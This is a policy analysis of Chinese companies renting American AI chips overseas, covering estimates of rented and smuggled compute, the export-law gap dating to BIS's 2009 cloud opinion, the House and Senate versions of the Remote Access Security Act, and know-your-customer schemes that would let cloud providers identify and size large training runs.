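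King calculates percentages from a smaller base than either total. King writes that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise China's computing by over 60 percent, which implies that China has at most about 1.1 million of its own. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for legally imported and Chinese-made chips, excluding smuggled ones.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, in November, put the rented share at about a fifth. If the rented pool is 1.2 million, the total would be around 6 million.

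| Estimate | Rented (millions) | Total (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 | about 6 (implied) | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |

Writing for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino tried to check the April total by estimating demand. He calculated that China needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running constantly for inference. Because chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, that requires 431,000 installed chips. He added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, which raised the estimate to 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

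The match is weak evidence. Dividing by 10 percent instead of 20 would raise Corvino's total to 5.6 million, and dividing by 30 percent would lower it to 1.9 million. He also seems to count some idle time twice, because the installed chips he divides by 20 percent already include idle ones. Dividing only the chips in use by 20 percent would give about 1.4 million.

### How smuggling changes the share

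Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates into an overall median of 660,000.

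Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the allegedly smuggled chips, so one new case can change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other large case is Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspections of its sites found only about 86,000, and Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. If they were found in another data center with a Chinese tenant, they would count as rented instead.

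Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with Epoch's median lowers the rented share in his table only from 36 to 34 percent. Even Epoch's upper limit of 1.6 million lowers it only to 26 percent, so smuggling alone can't account for the institute's 22 percent. Reaching that figure would also require many more Chinese-made chips or legal imports. Within Zakaria's own estimate, the uncertainty about renting matters more than the uncertainty about smuggling. With everything else at his medians, the rented share is 25 percent at the low end of his rental range and 50 percent at the high end.

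The choice of unit affects the share too. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but Zakaria counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because an H20 does much less arithmetic per second than an H100. However, the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Huawei's chips are hard to convert to H100-equivalents because outsiders don't know how close the chips come to their advertised performance.

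### Total capacity and large clusters

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the right measure is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the leading American developers, rather than national totals.

Inference can run on many small groups of chips because each request needs only a few. A large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network. A million H100-equivalents in scattered server rooms could therefore serve a great many users but could not easily train a frontier model. Some smuggled chips are scattered in this way. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

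ChinaTalk therefore made a separate estimate in November of the computing China could use to train its most advanced models, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The rented 1.2 million is about a third of this total, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. The rented share is higher than the one-fifth estimated for all computing because Chinese-made chips are more often in smaller clusters. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

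24 Chasa reports that China has 52 domestic AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each, or at least 520,000 chips in total. By Zakaria's conversions, 520,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips would equal 175,000 H100s, and the same number of the newer 910C chips would equal about 400,000.

In April, Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader objected that latency to China shouldn't matter much for training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right, since nearly all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. ChinaTalk's later estimate counts rented clusters as fully usable.

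A national share also does not show the large differences between companies. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do.

### Records that would narrow the range

The most useful record would be each cloud provider's total of chip-hours sold to customers whose ultimate parent company is Chinese. It would replace Zakaria's multiplier with a measurement, at least for providers that know who their customers' parent companies are. Zakaria thinks the neoclouds matter most here because they are the least understood. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for capacity.

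Public filings already identify some tenants. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese links, according to ChinaTalk. DayOne runs the two largest, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform," which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If both operators disclosed the number and type of chips their Chinese tenants use, researchers could replace much of the guesswork about Malaysia with a count.

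The US government may soon have better records than researchers do. Lin reports that, under BIS guidance from December 2026, some data center operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. BIS could learn from their applications who the tenants are and how much computing they use. Applications to BIS sometimes become public. In November, the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, about as much computing as China rents in total. BIS had returned the applications without acting on them.

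Customs records can help distinguish smuggling from renting, since rented chips never enter China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price Datasection paid for its B200 servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 59,000 chips, or 136,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little under half of Epoch's lower limit of 290,000 for smuggling by all routes.

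## The Remote Access Security Act and the law it would change

Renting out a chip falls outside American export law mainly because of a letter that BIS wrote in January 2009. A company had asked how the Export Administration Regulations applied to grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity is a service, and that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The service is therefore not an export, and the regulations do not cover it. BIS added that the provider has no duty to ask about its customers' nationality.

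The company also asked who is responsible when a customer copies the results of a job out of the country. Under the regulations, an exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and has the main interest in the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer, rather than the provider, gets the main benefit from exporting the results. But a customer in another country doesn't meet the location requirement, so when it downloads its own results, there is normally no exporter.

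BIS did set some limits. A provider that sends its customers software or technical instructions that are not publicly available may be exporting them. A separate rule requires Americans to get a license for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Being aware of a high probability that the service will do so counts as knowing. But the company had told BIS that it couldn't see what its customers ran, and a provider in that position will rarely know enough for the rule to apply.

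The same letter dealt with an existing restriction on remote use. Companies could export some computers under a license exception called APP, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which a job moves among many machines and nobody can tell which ones a customer is using. That reasoning fits a modern training cluster poorly, because a customer who reserves a thousand chips for a year is using specific, known machines.

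BIS extended the 2009 reasoning twice. In 2011 it considered "deemed exports," which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no license for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the 2009 letter's logic a bit at odds with normal export concepts. Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011) warned that BIS had addressed only a few situations and had put the burden of compliance on users.

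The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that people use on a server without downloading it, now called software as a service (SaaS). BIS found no export of software because the program stays on the server while the foreign user sends data and gets processed data back. The finding holds even when the user works for a foreign government and the program is encryption software that would be restricted as a download. Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the SaaS industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export.

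These letters answer particular questions and are not a full set of rules. BIS could presumably reverse them, but cloud companies have based their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) notes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If BIS announced that renting out computing power was one of these, a cloud company would have good grounds to sue.

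### What the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 added

The October 2022 rule restricted shipments to China of advanced chips and computers containing them. It also restricted items for use in Chinese supercomputers. One commenter told BIS that Chinese users could avoid the supercomputer controls by sending their work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The commenter added that Americans needed a license to help some Chinese chip factories, but that no similar rule covered help with supercomputing. In its reply, published with the October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) said that it shared the concern about rented computing and was still evaluating what to do.

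The 2023 rule put no restrictions on IaaS providers and only asked for comments on possible ones, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). Its main relevant change was the headquarters test, which stopped Chinese companies from freely buying advanced chips for their own data centers abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* that the test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud providers' foreign data centers. It advised BIS not to restrict American companies that rent computing to Chinese customers. CSET wrote this in response to the rule, before most of the large leases to ByteDance and Tencent.

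The wording of the headquarters test left it unclear whether the test covered those leases. As BIS describes it, the test applies to chips sent almost anywhere in the world "for an entity that is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. "For" could refer only to the company that buys the chips, or also to a tenant whose contract is the reason for the purchase. INF Tech's lease in Jakarta could fall under the broader reading, because the server maker had reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the chips.

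Some other language in the rule supports the broad reading. A note on chips made abroad with American technology applies the controls whenever a company headquartered in a D:5 country is a party to the transaction, and gives "end-user" as an example of a party. In ordinary speech, a tenant who trains a model on a chip is the chip's end user.

The narrow reading still fits better with what companies could have known at the time. BIS had concluded in 2009 that a tenant receives no item, and in the 2023 rule it treated rental as a problem it had yet to solve. In 2026, however, BIS claimed that some rentals of this kind had been barred all along.

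### Renting abroad and renting in America

When a chip goes to a data center abroad, BIS can attach conditions on remote use to the export license, similar to those in the old APP exception. It can do this only if the shipment needs a license, so to control rentals in countries such as Indonesia, BIS first had to require licenses for more shipments.

BIS has no obvious point at which to require a license when a customer in Shanghai rents chips located in the United States. Tan notes that selling the chips within the country is not an export, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Under the 2009 opinion, renting them to the customer is a service, and the provider is not the exporter of the finished model that the customer downloads.

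The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the rental of AI computing itself, both in the United States and abroad. It would make a larger difference at home, because BIS can already control rentals abroad indirectly, through the hardware, as it did in November 2026. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, has said that BIS has no authority to require a license when bad actors train AI models remotely, which is a fair description of rentals inside the United States but too strong for rentals abroad.

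Tan argues for closing both gaps together, because Chinese companies that lost access to data centers in Southeast Asia might otherwise turn to American ones.

### Two versions of the bill

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, on September 9, 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it as H.R. 2683 in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026. Senators McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025, with one cosponsor from each party.

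Both bills went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. H.R. 2683 was still there in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*, and Policy Soup listed S. 3519 at the same stage. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the text that the House passed, and U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Senate text, both add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act lets the government control, license and punish. However, the term covers very different things in each.

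| | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection, so IaaS, PaaS and SaaS | IaaS only |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
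| Finding by the Secretary of Commerce | The use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" to either, through software |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List names the items that BIS considers sensitive enough to describe individually, including advanced AI chips. US export jurisdiction is far wider. According to Latham & Watkins, it covers nearly everything in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American parts or technology. The 2024 bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), covered only items on the list and gave examples of dangerous uses, including quantum computers and hacking tools. The House's 2026 text is broader because it drops both the limit and the examples.

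The Senate bill's definition of users covers four countries, compared with 22 in Country Group D:5. It includes any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the four, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore would count. But the user must be outside the United States, so the bill would not cover ByteDance engineers in San Jose or Seattle who used a cluster in Virginia.

Both versions also leave out people who use a chip where it is located. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives were in the same place as the servers, so neither definition, read literally, covers the work they did there.

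The required findings may matter most in practice. A Secretary of Commerce could probably find that almost any use of advanced AI chips by a Chinese company "could pose a serious risk." "Has demonstrated" suggests that some harm or danger must already be visible. The Senate's examples include training a model that substantially lowers the barrier to making biological weapons, but a model can't have done that before it exists. The text doesn't settle whether the Secretary could rely on what earlier models trained on similar chips can do.

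Neither bill would immediately restrict any rentals if it became law, because BIS would first have to write regulations on which items, customers and uses need a license.

### A company that fine-tunes a model

Suppose an insurance software company in Shanghai wants to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. The company uploads the examples to an American cloud provider's managed training service, chooses a model from a menu and starts the job. The provider's software finds eight available H100s in Virginia and runs the job overnight, and the company downloads the new weights in the morning. Today this requires no license, because the provider has only sold a service.

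This case meets every requirement of H.R. 2683 except the Secretary's finding of risk. The chips are under US jurisdiction, and the company is a foreign person that reached them through a cloud computing service. The bill doesn't require a separate finding for each customer, so the Secretary could perhaps make one for all Chinese use of H100s. BIS could then require a license even for insurance software.

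S. 3519 would not apply to the insurance company, even though the chips are on the Commerce Control List, the company is Chinese, and its staff are in Shanghai. The bill covers IaaS, which it defines as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does: the customer controls the operating system and can install whatever software it likes. The insurance company is using PaaS, because it controls only its data and a few settings. If it had rented the same eight chips as bare servers and run the same program, the service would count as IaaS, and whether the bill applied would depend on the finding of risk.

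The distinction is hard to defend on security grounds because the resulting model could be identical either way. A developer of much more dangerous models could also use a managed platform, and cloud providers could redesign their products to stay outside the definition. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends adding PaaS to the Senate bill. Its proposed wording includes managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

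That would cover the insurance company's job, again subject to the finding of risk. But the word "operate" may cover more than IAPS intends. A business that sends questions to a model on someone else's server could be said to operate the model, and this kind of access is usually SaaS.

### Why SaaS would include access to AI models

When someone in Shanghai sends a question to an American AI model, the model's weights stay on a server in a data center and only the answer travels back. BIS considered a very similar situation in its 2014 opinion and found no export of software. A law that treats SaaS as remote access would supersede that conclusion and let BIS require a license before a foreigner uses the model.

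Limiting the law to chips would not prevent this. The model runs on controlled chips, so a person who gets an answer from it has used those chips over a network, if only for a few seconds. Whether BIS can control access to AI models therefore depends much more on which services the law covers than on which items it covers.

According to IAPS and Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House bill appears to cover SaaS. IAPS does not regard this as a reason to leave SaaS out. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may and may not do about AI models, so that the government relies less on powers written for other purposes. The government relied on such powers in its 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic models.

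### Whether to control cloud access

Supporters mostly appeal to consistency. They argue that if China may not buy a chip because of what it could do with the computing power, it makes little sense to let China rent the same power. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), Wyden calls remote access an "end-run" around export bans. The concern extends beyond commercial companies. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

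Unlike the buyer of a chip, a customer who rents one can't build it into an autonomous weapon, and the provider can cut off access at any time. These differences are a good argument against treating rented and purchased chips alike where the customer needs continuing access, as with inference. The argument is weaker for training, because a customer that has already copied out its model weights keeps them when the provider ends the lease. The case for applying the same rules to both is therefore strongest for large training runs.

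Controls could also give Washington something to bargain with. According to Tan, the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending newly expanded export controls. Chinese companies that can rent the best chips have less need for licenses to buy slightly worse ones, so blocking rentals would make those licenses more valuable. Washington might also be able to use the power to restrict rentals as a threat without exercising it.

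Opponents answer that the United States can carry out this threat only once. They say that cutting off rented computing now would gain it a little but leave it no quick way to slow Chinese AI in an emergency, and would give China more reason to develop its own chips. But if the United States waits, Chinese companies will keep the models they train in the meantime, and the threat will weaken as Huawei makes more chips. Tan thinks the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form if it keeps trying to limit China's access to frontier AI. Since BIS's November 2026 rule, the argument about saving the threat for later applies mainly to rentals inside the United States.

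China can retaliate, as it did in 2025. That year the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though American tariffs also played a part, and the two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, by Tan's figures, and American weapons makers need them. The episode is awkward for both sides of the debate, because export controls gave Washington something to trade, but it had to trade them for minerals it had been able to buy before.

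Another argument for leaving the cloud open is that American intelligence agencies can learn from it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan writes that they have the technical ability. Nobody outside government can say how much intelligence this collection has produced. If Chinese companies avoid American data centers to escape such surveillance, as Tan suspects, the agencies see relatively little of the work they care about most.

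If intelligence about Chinese AI development is valuable enough, the best policy might be to restrict rentals abroad but not in American data centers, so that Chinese developers move to where the agencies can watch them. Tan sees that shift as a reason to restrict both. The disagreement is over whether observing a Chinese training run is more valuable than preventing it, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle that.

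Cloud companies and chipmakers would lose business. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents more than 270 American companies, told BIS that possible IaaS controls were too broad and could harm American competitiveness. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that new rules would duplicate existing ones. Tan adds that the cost of checking customers could lead data centers in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips, and that the region might then adopt Chinese technical standards. Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

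For now, Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to spare for export, so a data center in Johor can't easily replace its Nvidia servers. That protects American sales, although nobody knows for how long. Supporters of controls also argue that rented American chips help Chinese developers catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and so take customers from American companies.

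The objection to the bill's breadth concerns the power it would grant, however BIS first used it. Under the House text, BIS could require a license for foreign use of an ordinary online program if the Secretary of Commerce decided that the use might pose a serious risk. A French architect who uses American drawing software in a web browser, for example, is a foreign person with remote access to an American item. No one has proposed regulating architects, and the Secretary would have to keep Congress informed of planned regulations. But the congressional committees could not veto them, and the power would have no end date.

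Better drafting would solve most of this problem. IAPS describes options for which items to cover, from everything under US jurisdiction to AI chips alone. It recommends covering items on the Commerce Control List, as the Senate bill does, and adding PaaS to the covered services. That would cover the bare servers and the managed platform in the insurance example without affecting the architect.

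## Know-your-customer checks and what a cloud provider can see

A license requirement for rented computing works only if the provider knows who its customer is, but BIS told cloud companies in 2009 that they had no duty to ask about nationality. American banks have had to ask such questions for decades. The law requires them to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Treasury. These duties are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

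Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, designed a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI chips. It was the first detailed KYC scheme for AI training, though Microsoft had already called for KYC rules in AI, and a 2021 executive order had directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, mainly to catch hackers. Egan and Heim wanted to find out which Chinese organizations were renting restricted chips and to give the US government early warning of dangerous models from any developer, including American ones.

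### How the scheme would work

The checks would apply only to customers who use more than a set amount of computing, measured in total operations. An operation is a single calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that amount in 2023.

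Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's running total of computing use from billing records. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off access if the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks. Few customers should reach it unexpectedly, because frontier training takes so much more computing than other work that most customers would be either far below the threshold or over it from the start.

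A customer over the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and lists of its directors and managers. The customer would also name its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it, and give their nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The provider would check all this against government registries, ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it, and keep a record of everyone it served or refused.

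The government would publish a profile of high-risk customers, and providers would report anyone who matched it. The suggested warning signs include being on the Entity List, having an unclear source of funding, and requesting far more computing than the best current models need. Other signs are much weaker evidence. For example, a British startup could match because one of its directors also works at a Chinese research institute.

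A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports. It could order a provider to suspend a customer, fine providers that broke the rules, and carry out its own spot checks. Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require a license before a provider sold above-threshold computing to an organization on the Entity List. They did not propose this for other Chinese companies, which could keep renting after the provider reported them. The government would use the reports to decide whether it needed further restrictions.

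GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, compares this with controls on chip sales. A seller can check the first buyer but cannot control later transfers, while a cloud provider can keep verifying its users for as long as they have access. If a customer is training a model, though, the provider has to do the checks before the customer copies out the finished weights.

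The history of bank regulation suggests that the rules would need real penalties. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and many banks ignored them. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting and more evasion by customers. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller burden for cloud companies because so few customers would cross the threshold. That seems right as long as the threshold stays near the frontier.

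### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks in January 2024. It based them on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than export control law. The act lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Trump had used it in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign users of American IaaS, because hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreigners who train large models, and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

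The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. The rule had no computing threshold for identity checks and covered every IaaS account, including free trials, and even some services that route web traffic. The checks themselves were less demanding. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but would verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The bureau left out national ID numbers because it considered requiring them too burdensome.

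The AI part would have required a provider to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreigner train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knew" had much the same broad meaning as in the export rules, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. The proposal did not say how large a model had to be, because the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. The Secretary could also make providers close or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country from which many people were misusing American servers.

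Companies had already raised objections when the department asked for advice in 2021. They said providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, though most required an email address and a payment method. Some predicted that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Others warned that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers.

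Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and it seems never to have become binding. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the direct basis for the reports on AI training, though his own 2021 order could still support the identity checks. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) reported that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

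The idea still has supporters. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), published by Vanderbilt University, includes customer checks in a wider plan for cloud regulation and provides sample legislation. In October 2026, ServerNews reported that IAPS had called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent advanced chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, the fuller version of the CNAS article, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that verification and reporting would close the gap that let Chinese organizations use restricted computing undetected.

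That claim is a little too strong, since Datasection, for one, clearly knew who was renting its chips. The government did not. Checks would have given it this information for American providers, but the leases were legal and would have gone ahead. Checks can stop a customer only if a rule limits who may rent. The United States adopted such a rule for data centers abroad in November 2026, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes it as requiring chip sellers to know their customer's customer.

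### What a provider learns without reading customer data

A provider can learn a good deal about a training run from information it already collects to bill customers and keep its machines working. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that this allows cloud companies to serve as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of computing use, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

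The table summarizes their account of what providers have, based on interviews and published privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | By altering the job, which probably slows it |
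| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | By altering the job, which probably slows it |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | The provider has no independent record |

The provider's most reliable information is therefore about its own machines. For example, it can be very confident that someone used 4,000 chips for six weeks, but much less confident about who that was.

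A provider can recognize a large training run by its steady load, regular bursts of traffic between chips and very little outside traffic. Inference for the public usually looks different, because requests arrive from outside all the time and their number rises and falls with users' daily activity. Six cloud companies interviewed by Heim and colleagues said that providers often collect this kind of information anyway, to make their services run better.

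Software can look for these patterns automatically. Researchers trained one program on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computing cluster, and it was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. This shows that technical records contain a lot of information about a job, but recognizing a secret frontier training run is a different task, and the result does not show that a provider could do it. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use.

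Even an error rate of 5 percent could be too high. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a month, ten of them large training runs, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would wrongly flag about 500 jobs and correctly flag nine or ten. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of connected chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that it should also ask those customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with technical records, and investigate any mismatch.

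Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. A company that uses a finished model to write training data for another model is also running inference, but with a steady load and few outside requests. A provider could easily misclassify either job if it relied only on power and network records.

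### Calculating the size of a run

Estimating how much computing a customer used is easier than working out what the customer used it for. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the job achieves (its utilization), and the job's running time in seconds.

Take a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 16-bit precision, each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

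10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The customer's total is three times the 10²⁵ training operations above which the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models. The 2023 US order required developers to report at 10²⁶, about three times the customer's total. At $1.60 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Tencent's deal with Oracle, the lease would cost about $35 million. The provider could check the customer's identity while negotiating the contract.

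The provider knows exactly how many chips the customer used and for how long, but may have to guess the utilization and arithmetic precision. At full utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. No real job reaches full utilization, but billing records alone could not rule out a run above the American threshold.

The customer may also have spent much of the time on experiments. Egan and Heim say that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. If that applies here, the final run took between 0.8 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and could fall on either side of the European threshold. A customer's total is an upper limit on any single run, so it works better for deciding whom to question than for proving that someone broke a rule.

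Even a lease as small as INF Tech's in Jakarta could exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its 2,304 chips would pass that total in about 55 days at the B200's speed and 40 percent utilization. The warnings that Egan and Heim propose would come around days 28 and 44. The provider could also calculate on the day of signing that the lease allows enough computing to pass the threshold, since those chips could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year.

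Any fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more computing every year, so more of them exceed the threshold and the checks become a larger burden. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so some capable models fall below the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. This is sensible, but the adjustment can only come after someone has trained the more efficient model.

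### Ways around the checks

A beneficial-ownership check would have caught some of the known attempts at concealment more easily than others. The company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia rented computing power through a Kuala Lumpur firm with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company. A check of the directors alone would have found no link to China. To find the real owner, the provider would have had to learn who owned the holding company, which may have been registered in a place that keeps ownership secret. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and its owners. A provider can afford to do this for 50 customers, but it would be too expensive for 50,000.

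The 25 percent test also differs from export law because it identifies people, while the chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If five investors each hold 20 percent of a Chinese company, none of them meets the ownership test, though one might still meet the test of substantial control. A provider checking for export purposes would have to ask about the parent company separately.

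Identifying a customer's owner does not prevent a sale that the law allows. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the subsidiaries could buy the services legally.

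Customers can also divide their work among several providers. Bank customers similarly split large cash payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Training a model in two data centers at once is difficult, but a developer could start the run with one provider, copy a checkpoint to another and continue there. If each half of the run used 60 percent of the threshold, neither provider would have to complete any checks.

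But each provider would have received the 50 percent warning, so they could discover the split by sharing their records. American antitrust law makes competitors cautious about exchanging customer information, and Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest. It would catch a customer that used the same name with both providers, but would miss one that used two shell companies unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

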